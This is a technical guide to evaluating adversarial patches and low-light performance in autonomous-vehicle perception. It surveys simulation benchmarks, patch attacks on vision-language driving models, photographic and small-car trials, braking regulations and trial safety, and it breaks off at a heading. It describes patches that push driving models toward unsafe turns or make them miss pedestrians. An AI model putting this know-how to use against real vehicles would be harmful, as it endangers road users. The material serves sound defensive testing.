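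The attacks cut the detectors' average recall, the share of objects found, by up to 50% for vehicles but by less than 20% for pedestrians. The strongest attack on vehicles had a success rate above 70%, while others were below 20%. These rates are relative losses, so a fall in recall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%. The detectors that scored best on ordinary benchmarks were not always the hardest to fool, so a buyer can't infer resistance to attack from a high score.

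PADetBench is less useful for a stop-sign test than its size suggests. Many of its attacks cover a whole car or garment, and the title of the 2025 journal version mentions textures as well as patches. Only three of its 23 attacks target road signs, and Lian and colleagues included signs mainly to show that others could extend the benchmark. They also found that attacks performed differently than the original papers reported, which they attribute to newer detectors and harder conditions. The simulator could also have caused the difference by drawing the patterns inaccurately, and simulated results alone cannot rule this out.

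PADetBench tested detectors on their own, whereas *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested patches on three complete, unmodified driving programs from a public CARLA competition. Patches meant to stop the car often worked on several programs. Patches meant to steer it off course had to mislead the vision model and also overcome the rest of the program. Two of the programs, for example, ignore the predicted path if it differs too much from the next GPS point, and steer towards that point instead. A test of the vision model alone would have counted some patches as successful even though the car stayed on course.

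Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which describes the scene in words and recommends an action. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) compared three such systems, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario, the car approached a pedestrian on a crossing at 30 km/h, with an adversarial patch on a bus shelter's advertising panel. In the other, it drove past a billboard at 85 km/h, and the patch was meant to make the model recommend turning right, into a concrete barrier.

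| System | Unsafe recommendation, baseline | Unsafe recommendation, with patch | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 73.5% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

The rates of unsafe recommendations cover frames from both scenarios, while the pedestrian figures cover only the crossing. The patches worked best between 10 and 25 m. A car at 30 km/h needs about 16 m for a gentle stop, so these errors occurred at distances where braking still mattered. In the crossing scenario, LeapVAD recommended the unsafe action in 68.4% of frames and mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2%. These add up to more than 100%, so it did both in at least 16.6% of frames. However, Fernandez and colleagues found mentions by searching for keywords, which might also count phrases like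 "no pedestrians".

The difference from the baseline is large, but Fernandez and colleagues give no separate result for an ordinary advertisement or a random pattern on the same panel. Their highway figures are also hard to reconcile. They report that the attack failed beyond about 30 m and within 5 m. A car at 85 km/h covers the 25 m in between in about a second, enough for two or three frames at their half-second sampling interval, yet they report about seven or eight misleading frames in a row. The car may have slowed down, or the patch may have worked from farther away than reported. They cite earlier work as showing that weaknesses found in simulation "reliably transfer" to physical systems, but leave trials on a closed course to future work.

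Simulators can also be connected to real equipment. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform built on CARLA that supports hardware-in-the-loop and vehicle-in-the-loop tests, which typically feed simulated scenes to a car's own computer or to a complete car. These tests include the real electronics, but the patch is still simulated.

A team has good reason to study a real site if the simulated errors occur before the car must brake, last long enough to affect its behaviour, and do not also occur with a plain poster in the same place.

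### Reconstructing a real scene

A simulated junction may look nothing like the real junction where a sign stands. *AdvScene*, by Xiaoyong Yuan and Lan Zhang of Clemson University, describes a way to build a digital copy of a real place and view a patch in it from any direction.

The tester photographs the bare object and its surroundings from many positions. Software turns the photographs into a cloud of small, soft-edged, partly transparent coloured blobs and adjusts them until pictures rendered from the cloud match the photographs. This technique, called 3D Gaussian splatting, can then produce views from new positions. The tester picks one view, called the anchor view, and uses an existing method to make a patch for it, which stays fixed from then on.

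Inserting the patch into the cloud is the hard part, because only the anchor view shows how the patch should look. Blobs that look right from there might float in front of the sign or smear across the background when seen from the side. AdvScene recolours some of the blobs already on the object's surface and adds new ones that must stay close to that surface. It also compares other views with the original reconstruction to keep everything outside the patch unchanged.

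Finally, the software renders the scene with and without the patch under many viewing conditions, and the tester runs the model on each image. One viewing condition, written θ, combines the direction in which the camera points, its position relative to the object, and its zoom and image offset. If Θ is the set of all conditions under study and S(θ) is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, then

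operational envelope = {θ in Θ : S(θ) = 1}

No one can test every condition, so AdvScene tests a sample and reports the success rate within ranges of distance, angle and other settings. The main experiments produce 2,457 views per scene by varying nine settings one at a time, so they reveal little about a sign that is both distant and at a sharp angle.

Yuan and Zhang tested whether the renderings predict the effect of a real patch, using seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They made a patch for each, printed it, attached it and photographed the object from many positions, averaging about 305 images per scene. For every photograph of a patched object, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the reconstruction from there. They also tried a simpler method, which reshaped the flat patch for each view and pasted it onto a rendering of the scene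 without the patch. They ran the same classifier on all three sets of images.

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | AdvScene rendering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
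| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All images | All angles | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

Pasted and printed patches differ most clearly in close views at 45 degrees or more, where the pasted patch succeeded in 59.85% of images and the printed one in 0.19%. Yuan and Zhang explain that a pasted patch can keep a front-facing look that a real one loses when seen from the side. This is probably less of a problem for REAP, which tilts each patch with its sign. The choice of objects may also affect the comparison. At 1 to 3 m, the printed patch succeeded in 66.89% of views at the same angles. Moving back a metre or two is unlikely to cause such a rise by itself, so the two distance groups may consist mostly of different objects.

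AdvScene's headline figure is 99.30% agreement with the physical photographs, compared with 93.54% for pasting. The formula is

agreement = 100% − |success rate in renderings − success rate in photographs|

Over all images, the two rates are 45.96% and 45.26%, a difference of 0.70 points, but overestimates in some groups cancel underestimates in others. Averaging the agreement scores of the eight groups with equal weight gives about 94% for AdvScene and 81% for pasting. This average shows lower agreement for AdvScene than the overall rates do, but a larger advantage over pasting.

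That advantage disappears beyond 3 m, where AdvScene's agreement falls to 82.53% and 85.45%, while pasting scores 89.19% and 88.09%. Even the lower scores overstate the agreement, because the formula subtracts one rate from the other, which makes large relative errors look small when both rates are low. For example, a predicted success rate of 42.17% is only 17.47 percentage points above a real rate of 24.70%, but it is an overestimate of about 70%. The score also compares overall rates rather than individual images, so two sets of images with 45% success each would agree perfectly even if the attack succeeded from different positions in each.

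Yuan and Zhang suggest that small targets magnify errors in the reconstruction and in the estimated camera position, and they restrict their main conclusions to near and medium distances. This is a serious limit for a road test because, even at 30 km/h, the stop-sign claim requires the system to detect the sign by the time the car is about 16 m away.

AdvScene then applied the method to 59 scenes from a collection of object photographs and 28 driving scenes with road signs. Patches that worked in the anchor view often failed once the camera moved. In the driving scenes, the envelope was lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only, and it differed between two detectors tested on the same scenes. These findings are plausible, but the check against printed patches does not fully cover them, because it used a classifier and the driving scenes used detectors. The method also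 requires a mostly static scene, and AdvScene did not test changes in lighting, weather or motion blur.

For now, a reconstruction is best used for planning physical trials. If its predicted envelope includes distances and angles relevant to the vehicle, the team can print the patch and take most of its photographs near the envelope's edges, where a small prediction error matters most.

### Photographing printed patches

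A photograph includes the effects of the printer, paper, light and camera, so the tester doesn't have to model them. But the tester can't repeat the photograph exactly, because clouds move and the camera's position varies slightly between shots.

The largest early collection is *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), which contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. Each patch was meant to make one of three detectors report an object that was not there, such as an apple or a person. In the summer of 2019, 20 volunteers photographed the patches with their phones in public places, indoors and outdoors. The researchers also pasted the patches into stored images. They counted an attack as successful when the detector reported an object in roughly the same place as the patch. The table covers patches tested on the detector they were made for.

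| Detector | Intended object, pasted | Intended object, printed | Any object, pasted | Any object, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Printing may not explain the whole drop, because the pasted patches were also larger. They covered 5% to 25% of the image, while a photographed patch generally covered about 2%. Among patches that filled less than a tenth of the image, Faster R-CNN reported the intended object more often in photographs (15%) than when the patch was pasted (7%). The share of cases in which it reported any object still fell, from 80% for pasted patches to 41% for photographs. Braunegg and colleagues describe the digital results as an upper limit, but patches made for SSD also fooled Faster R-CNN more often in photographs (14%) than when pasted (8%).

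Some of the detections counted under "any object" may not be due to the optimised pattern. Detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts or frisbees, and they might do the same with a plain coloured card. APRICOT can't settle this because every photograph contains a patch, and there are no matched pictures of a blank card. The volunteers chose their own positions, so only 1.5% of the photographs show a patch at more than 45 degrees. APRICOT is therefore good evidence that some printed patches work in ordinary places, but it can't establish the range of conditions in which they work.

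Many papers include a much smaller photographic trial. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports one on a speed limit sign with printed patches, photographed once from each of four distances up to 4.58 m. Across the four photographs, four standard classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions trained with the paper's method did so in 12. With so few photographs, glare in one could have changed a quarter of the results. The trial shows that the method can work on this sign, but gives little evidence of how often it would work on others.

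A small trial that finds no effect is just as hard to interpret. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, studied printed patterns on vehicles seen from the air. Their simulation predicted a success rate of 12.1%, after subtracting the effect of a control pattern of the same size. The physical trial detected no effect, but it was so small that it could rule out only rates above 13.3%. Shrestha and colleagues therefore report that it neither confirms nor excludes a gap between simulation and reality. A team can avoid this by calculating, before it prints anything, how many photographs it needs to detect the predicted effect.

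Testers should also print more than the one patch that does best in digital tests. In another aerial study, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), the patch configuration that did best digitally was generally not the best once printed.

A test on a vehicle is justified when a printed patch causes more errors than a plain card of the same size in photographs taken with the type of camera the vehicle uses.

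### Small vehicles

A small research car adds a fixed camera, an onboard computer that has to keep up with the video, and in principle the ability to brake or steer. Researchers can test it in a laboratory with little risk to anyone.

D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, used the Quanser QCar, a small car made for research and teaching. They trained a detector on road signs pasted into backgrounds from the car's camera, then placed a printed stop sign in front of the car. They tested three optimised patches made by a generator of natural-looking images, along with plain white and black squares. For each combination of patch, size, position and distance, they ran the detector for 15 seconds and recorded its average confidence, from 0 to 1, that a stop sign was present. The table shows how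 the largest patches changed that confidence.

| Distance | Confidence, bare sign | Plain white | Plain black | Three optimised patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.29 to −0.31 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 to −0.15 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 to −0.01 |

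The plain squares are the most useful part of the design because, without these controls, the whole drop would have seemed to come from the optimised patterns. At 0.30 m the white square produced about three quarters of the largest drop, so most of the effect came from covering part of the sign. At 0.60 m the black square caused a larger drop than any of the optimised patches, and at 0.90 m the white square did.

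At 0.45 m and beyond, most of the effects were also smaller than the variation in confidence for the bare sign, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 with no steady trend over distance. Even the lowest average in the table, about 0.40, would still count as a detection under YOLO v2's default threshold of 0.25, though confidence may have fallen lower in individual frames or patch positions.

The distances are short even for a scale model. If the sign was a tenth of full size, 0.90 m corresponds to 9 m on a road, well under the 16 m stopping distance at 30 km/h. At 0.30 m, the largest patch alone covered about 14% of the camera image. By comparison, a full-size stop sign 10 m from the 2,000-pixel camera in the earlier examples would cover about 1% of a 1,920 by 1,080 image.

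The car and the sign also stood still throughout, so the trial tested the same things as a camera on a tripod connected to the car's computer would have. D'Urso and colleagues plan to let the detector control the brakes and to measure how much later the car detects the sign and how far it misses its stopping point. The best justification for the cost of a full-size trial would be a moving small car that stops late or not at all with the patch, but stops correctly with a plain square of the same size, at distances that correspond to the real braking deadline.

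## Testing lighting and distance without a patch

Testers should first run the detector without a patch to measure how often poor light or distance alone makes it miss the sign. These runs also show which conditions are worth testing with a patch. If the detector already misses the bare sign in 70% of runs under some condition, a patch can raise the miss rate there by at most 30 percentage points.

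The results are useful even if no patch trial follows, because every driver drives at dusk and in low sun, but very few will ever encounter an adversarial patch.

### Measuring the light

"Dusk" covers a range of more than a hundred to one in brightness, so testers need to measure the light. Illuminance is the amount of light that falls on a surface, in lux. Direct summer sun gives about 100,000 lux, an overcast day perhaps 10,000, and a full moon about 0.2. Luminance is the amount of light that leaves a surface in a given direction, in candelas per square metre (cd/m²), and it determines how bright the surface looks to a camera. For a matte surface,

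luminance = reflectance × illuminance ÷ π

Under 10,000 lux, white paper that reflects 80% of the light has a luminance of about 2,500 cd/m², and black cloth that reflects 4% has about 130.

Road signs do not follow this formula at night, because their sheeting is retroreflective, meaning that it sends light back towards its source. A car's headlights are close to its camera, so the camera receives much of the returned light. The light that reaches the sign also depends on distance:

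illuminance = headlight intensity ÷ distance²

The table assumes headlights that send 1,600 candelas towards the sign and sheeting that returns 100 cd/m² for each lux. In practice, both values change with angle.

| Distance | Light on the sign | Luminance of white paper | Luminance of sign sheeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 1 lux | 0.25 cd/m² | 100 cd/m² |
| 20 m | 4 lux | 1.0 cd/m² | 400 cd/m² |
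| 10 m | 16 lux | 4.1 cd/m² | 1,600 cd/m² |

At every distance the sheeting is about 400 times as bright as the paper. A sign printed on ordinary paper is therefore a poor substitute for a real sign at night, even if the two look alike by day. The table also shows that distance and light change together when headlights are the only source. A tester who wants to separate their effects needs some runs under fixed lamps.

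A lux meter held flat against the sign measures the light that falls on it. A second reading at the camera, with the meter facing the road ahead, measures light from low sun and oncoming headlights, which may hardly affect the first reading. For retroreflective material, the tester also needs a luminance meter aimed at the sign from the camera's position.

### How the camera changes the scene

Two scenes with the same light on the sign can produce very different images because automatic exposure adjusts the exposure time and signal amplification to suit the whole picture, or a chosen part of it. This can take several frames, so a car's camera may record a few washed-out images as the car leaves a tunnel.

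In poor light, the camera exposes for longer, which blurs moving objects, and amplifies the signal, which adds noise. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 cm during a 20-millisecond exposure. As it approaches a sign, the sign gets larger in the image, but the blur also gets worse. With the 2,000-pixel camera from the earlier examples, a sign 4 m to one side of the camera's path blurs across about 1.5 pixels at 39 m and about 9 pixels at 16 m.

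When the camera merges several shots to capture a wider range of brightness (high-dynamic-range processing), the sign's contrast in the final image can depend on what else is in view. For example, adding a bright lamp at the edge of the frame may change how the sign looks in the image, even if the light falling on the sign stays the same.

Glare works differently. Light from the sun or a headlight scatters in the windscreen and lens and spreads a veil over the image. If the sign and its background have luminances S and B, and the veil adds V to both, then

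contrast = (S − B) ÷ (B + V)

With S at 100 cd/m² and B at 20 cd/m², the contrast is 4 without glare. A veil of 60 cd/m² reduces it to 1. A dirty windscreen scatters more light, so testers should clean it before each session or include dirt as a test condition.

A shadow across part of a sign can leave the lit part perhaps ten times as bright as the shaded part. A single lux reading in the middle of the sign would not show this difference, so the tester should measure both parts and photograph the edge of the shadow.

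People rarely notice lamp flicker, and most light meters average it out. Many lamps pulse at twice the mains frequency, or 100 times a second in Europe and 120 in the United States. With short exposures, a camera taking 30 frames a second captures a European lamp at three different points in its cycle, so the brightness pattern repeats every three frames. An American lamp completes exactly four cycles between frames, so every frame may be equally bright or equally dark. A result from one test site may therefore not hold at another with the same lux reading.

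### Choosing the conditions and the number of runs

The light levels should come from the operational design domain. If the manufacturer specifies only "daylight", the tester and the commissioner have to agree on a lower limit in lux before testing.

Distance is easiest to test with a parked car and a sign at marked distances, for example 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60 m. Parking removes motion blur. If the detector finds the sign from 60 m when parked but only from 35 m while moving, the sign's size in pixels is not the main problem. Hundreds of frames from one parked position are nearly identical, so the tester should count them as one observation.

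In the moving runs, the tester changes one factor at a time from a reference condition, then tests the combinations most likely to cause trouble. The grid below tests the stop-sign claim, which requires the detector to find the sign before the car comes within 40 m. The claim covers only dry daylight, but the commissioner in this example also wants to know what happens after sunset.

| Condition | Light on the sign | Speed | Runs |
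|---|---|---|---|
| Day reference, overcast | About 10,000 lux | 30 km/h | 30 |
| Dull day | About 2,000 lux | 30 km/h | 30 |
| Low sun ahead | As measured | 30 km/h | 30 |
| Shadow across half the sign | Two readings | 30 km/h | 30 |
| Higher speed | About 10,000 lux | 50 km/h | 30 |
| Higher speed, low sun ahead | As measured | 50 km/h | 30 |
| Dusk | 100 to 400 lux | 30 km/h | 30 |
| Night reference, dipped headlights | Under 0.2 lux before headlights | 30 km/h | 30 |
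| Night, oncoming headlights | As measured | 30 km/h | 30 |
| Night, higher speed | Under 0.2 lux before headlights | 50 km/h | 30 |

This makes 300 runs, or about 15 hours of driving at three minutes per run. Testing every combination of four light levels, two speeds, glare or no glare, and shadow or no shadow would take 960 runs.

Thirty runs are enough to find serious weaknesses. If the detector finds the sign in all 30, the tester can rule out a failure rate above about 10% with 95% confidence. Establishing the claim's limit of 2% at the same confidence takes 149 runs without a failure. A sensible plan is to run the grid first and then make 150 new runs in the worst daylight condition, which brings the total to 450.

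Dusk runs take the longest to schedule. After sunset the light halves roughly every four or five minutes, so it stays between 100 and 400 lux for about ten minutes, long enough for three or four runs. Thirty runs take eight to ten evenings, or half as many days if the team also works at dawn.

The team should repeat the reference condition at the start and end of each session to detect drift, such as a lens getting dirty or a headlight moving out of alignment. With five runs at the start and five at the end of each session, three daytime sessions supply the 30 day-reference runs in the table, and three night sessions supply the 30 night-reference runs. If the sign was detected from 70 m at the start of a session but only from 50 m at the end, something other than the planned conditions changed, and the team should find out what before using the runs in between.

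The record of each run should include the time, cloud cover, rain, visibility, whether the road was wet (a wet road reflects headlights), and the sun's height and direction relative to the car. It should also include the camera's exposure time and amplification, if available.

### Official night-time braking tests

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. Official tests use a complete car and a dummy, so they measure the car's behavior but show little about which component failed.

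The US rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which the road-safety regulator NHTSA issued in May 2024. Its daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux at the test surface, and its dark tests allow at most 0.2 lux, about the light of a full moon. In the dark tests, the car must avoid an adult dummy at speeds up to 65 km/h, depending on the scenario, with both dipped and full headlights. The daylight tests exclude runs towards or away from a low sun, which makes results easier to repeat but means a car can pass without being tested in that glare.

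News reports often quote higher speeds for the same rule. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, explain that cars must brake automatically at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian. The braking does not have to prevent a crash at those speeds. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph.

The rule is in force, but carmakers do not have to comply yet. NHTSA (2024) granted parts of the industry's petitions for changes that November, leaving the rule largely as it was, and a trade group challenged it in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold in February 2025, and it was still on hold in April 2026. In late November 2026 the regulator proposed postponing the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. The delay is not final, although it sounds final in the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department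 Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. According to 林's (2026) Taiwanese news report, *美擬延後自動緊急煞車強制令兩年 放寬車廠至2031年合規*, the public has 60 days to comment, and small manufacturers would have until September 2032 to comply.

The reason for the delay is some evidence about the technology. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, as saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", and lists performance in low light among the areas for improvement. 林 reports that carmakers had technical difficulties testing 2025 models. Safety campaigners object to the extra time. Chase (2026), in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, calls the delay unnecessary and points out that the same department is speeding up the introduction of autonomous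 vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings, added night-time pedestrian tests in 2018. Some take place under street lamps and others on a dark road with only the car's headlights. Before Euro NCAP revised its protocols in 2026, cars approached at up to 60 km/h and could earn points for slowing down even if they still hit the dummy. A good Euro NCAP score therefore doesn't mean a car would meet the American no-contact requirement.

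AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that cars tested by AAA, the American motoring organisation, avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025. The size of the improvement depends partly on which cars AAA chose in each year.

### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested whether reflective clothing, which makes pedestrians easier for drivers to see, also helps automatic braking systems. They did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, towards an adult-sized dummy at 25 mph (40 km/h), and varied the road lighting and the dummy's clothes. Autobody News' *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention* shows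 the four outfits side by side: all black, all white, black with reflective strips, and black trousers with a reflective jacket.

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru avoided it in all but one. These figures combine all the outfits, so measuring the effect of reflective material requires comparing results between outfits. The Honda and the Mazda failed to stop when the dummy wore reflective strips, as Ionescu (2025) also reports in *Study*. In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls this "untenable" because roadway workers and cyclists wear such clothes for safety.

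Exposure may be part of the explanation. Strips hundreds of times brighter than the cloth around them could saturate the image, or make the camera darken everything else, so that the software receives a few bright bars and no recognisable person. The trial can't confirm this, because it recorded how the cars braked and not what their cameras captured. The results do show that adding light can make a braking system worse, an effect that would not have appeared in a test with only black and white clothing.

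The Subaru's result shows that the problem is avoidable, though the cars differ in too many ways to say which design choice was responsible. AAA's tests also found differences between cars. High-visibility clothing improved avoidance at night in some and led to a complete loss of detection in others, according to AASHTO Journal. Testers therefore cannot assume that black clothing is the hardest case, and should test reflective clothing separately on each model of car.

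### Emergency lights

Tests at steady light levels don't show how flashing lights affect a detector. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) examined seven commercial driver-assistance systems, four detectors and 14 patterns of emergency lighting. They found that a detector's confidence in a car could rise and fall with the flashes, at times dropping below the detection threshold.

Average confidence can hide brief detection failures. Suppose a lamp flashes twice a second and the detector's confidence swings between 0.2 and 0.8. At 30 frames a second, each cycle lasts 15 frames. With a threshold of 0.25, the detector would miss the car for a few frames in every cycle, even though its average confidence is 0.5. Flash tests should therefore record the lowest confidence and the longest run of missed frames, using video that covers many cycles.

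Feldman and colleagues also proposed software called Caracetamol to reduce the effect. They report that on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN it raised the average confidence by 0.20 and the lower bound by 0.33, and narrowed the range of fluctuation by 0.33. The gain at the lower bound matters most because detectors miss objects when confidence is low. The software processes 30 to 50 frames a second, fast enough for many car cameras. Four existing methods for removing flare from images were too slow or not effective enough.

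The research began with reports that Teslas using Autopilot had hit 16 stationary emergency vehicles between 2018 and 2021. In Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*, Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, says the team suspected the flashing lights from the start because ambulances, police cars and fire engines have different shapes. The experiments show that such lights can disrupt a detector, but not that this caused the crashes, and the researchers are unsure whether any carmaker uses the detectors they tested. Inattentive drivers or a system that responds poorly to stationary vehicles could also explain the crashes.

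### The investigation of Tesla's software in reduced visibility

Crash reports cover complete cars in ordinary use, but nobody controlled the conditions or repeated the same drive in clear air for comparison. The most relevant current case is NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The suspected defect is that the software fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded camera performance and fails to warn the driver appropriately.

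By then investigators had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect the conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

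In June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, Tesla began developing an update to how its cars detect poor visibility. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time, so even if Tesla is right, the other six would probably have happened anyway.

The crashes involved glare, fog or airborne dust, so they provide little evidence about performance in darkness. NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear rain. A car could pass every FMVSS 127 test in darkness and still have the suspected defect.

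In the letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for much of what a controlled test would measure, including the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscuring condition after it first comes into view, and how long after that it gives any warning. If Tesla has measured these, the results would show whether the system can detect a hazard before it needs to brake, which nine crash reports cannot establish.

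The reports also don't contain enough information to calculate a failure rate. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but a rate for glare or fog would require the miles driven in those conditions. The crash count may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that limits in its own data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for all or part of eight questions, including those on the individual crashes and on Tesla's own tests. Answers to the questions on detection distance and warning times were still due on 12 August. By early December NHTSA had not closed the case or announced a recall.

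## Keeping road-vehicle trials safe and lawful

A patch trial, unlike the lighting tests, is an attempt to make the system fail. If it succeeds while software is controlling a car, the car may run through a junction, brake hard for no reason or leave its lane. The team should therefore plan every run as if the patch will work, even if it rarely worked in simulation.

### The least hazardous trial that answers the question

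The software often does not need to control the car. The stop-sign claim is about when a detector finds the sign, so a person can drive toward the sign while the detector processes the camera's images with no connection to the brakes, and a missed sign affects only the log. The software needs to control the brakes only when a trial tests how the complete car behaves. Before that trial, tests with photographs or a small vehicle should already have shown that the patch causes more errors than a plain card.

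The team then works out how each kind of run could hurt someone and chooses a safeguard for each hazard. For a car that brakes and steers itself, the analysis might begin like this.

| Hazard | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The car does not stop for the patched sign | An empty run-off area beyond the stop line |
| The car brakes hard for an object that is not there | No vehicle follows the test car |
| The car swerves | Staff and equipment stay behind barriers, away from the lane |
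| A visitor or another vehicle enters the site | Locked gates, and a radio call that halts the run |
| The driver trusts the car to brake and reacts late | A marked point where the driver takes over if the car has not slowed |
| The driver cannot see staff at night | Nobody leaves the barriers until the car has parked |

Staff should not count on the car's own emergency braking. In the IIHS trial, two of the three cars failed to stop for a dummy wearing reflective strips, and marshals often wear similar strips at night.

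The owners of the site and the vehicle both need to agree in writing, knowing that the team will try to cause the car to make mistakes. A lease or rental contract may forbid such tests. An ordinary motor policy may exclude them, so the team should also ask the insurer.

A site is closed only if the team controls every entrance. An empty supermarket car park does not qualify, because anyone can drive in. Suitable sites have included a restricted test area in Karlsruhe and, for a trial of commercial cars, a rooftop hidden from public roads.

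### Speed, targets and the people who can stop a run

The energy of a collision rises with the square of speed, so a car at 50 km/h hits with 2.8 times the energy it has at 30 km/h. The speed cap should be the lowest speed at which the team can test its claim. A result at 30 km/h doesn't support a claim about 50 km/h, so a team that needs the higher speed should work up to it in steps. Anything the car might hit should be a soft target, such as a foam dummy or an inflatable car, and never a person. The sign should stand on a lightweight post that gives way when hit.

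A trained safety driver sits at the controls, but the empty space beyond the line is more dependable protection because the driver cannot always stop the car in time. Suppose the driver starts braking 1.5 seconds after the car passes the point where it should have detected the sign, and brakes hard at 7 m/s². From 30 km/h, the car needs about 17 m to stop. The detection deadline for a gentle stop at that speed was about 16 m from the line, so the car overshoots the line by a metre or two. At 50 km/h, the driver needs about 35 m and has 39 m, but another half-second of hesitation would add 7 m and take the car past the line.

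The driver's controls also have to work when the software goes wrong. BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), a British specification also known as PAS 1881, covers how to establish that the manual override is reliable. At the start of each session, a team can at least try the brake, the steering and the off switch at walking pace.

A second person, independent of the research, should be able to stop any run by radio without giving a reason. The driver is too busy for this job, and the lead researcher has an interest in finishing the runs. A programme the size of the earlier 300-run grid involves about 15 hours of driving, so the team should split it between drivers or over several days to limit tiredness.

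The team should write its stopping rules before the first run and sort them by whether they end the run, the session or the whole trial. A person on the track or a lost radio link ends the run. A missing print, a failed override check or a driver who takes over later than planned ends the session until someone has found the cause. An injury or an unplanned collision ends the trial until people outside the team have reviewed it.

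The rules should also specify how to count a run that the driver interrupts. Drivers will intervene most often when the patch works, so discarding those runs would remove many of the failures the team is trying to measure.

### Controlling the printed patches

A patch that fools the test car may also fool another driver's car. Before the team puts up a patch, someone should travel along every nearby public road and check that the test sign will be out of view, including from the height of a lorry cab. An unpatched test sign needs the same check, because a stop sign visible through a fence could make a passing car brake. The team covers the sign between runs.

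Every printed copy of a patch gets a number, including spares, colour tests and spoiled prints. One person signs the copies out and back in, and nobody leaves until the count matches. If the wind carries a print over the fence, the session stops while the team looks for it. After the trial, the team takes down every patch and either locks the prints away for a repeat trial or shreds them. The image files need similar control, and so do photographs, because someone could print a working patch from a sharp, front-on picture in a press release.

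*MAGIC* (2024), a paper on generating patches with language models, lists similar safeguards. The researchers kept the attacks out of sight of automated vehicles on public roads, gave access only to verified researchers and tracked the patches they generated. APRICOT's 20 volunteers, by contrast, carried printed patches into public places to photograph them. The danger was probably small, since the patches targeted research detectors, but a team whose patch works on a car's own detector shouldn't copy this method.

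### Why public signs are off limits

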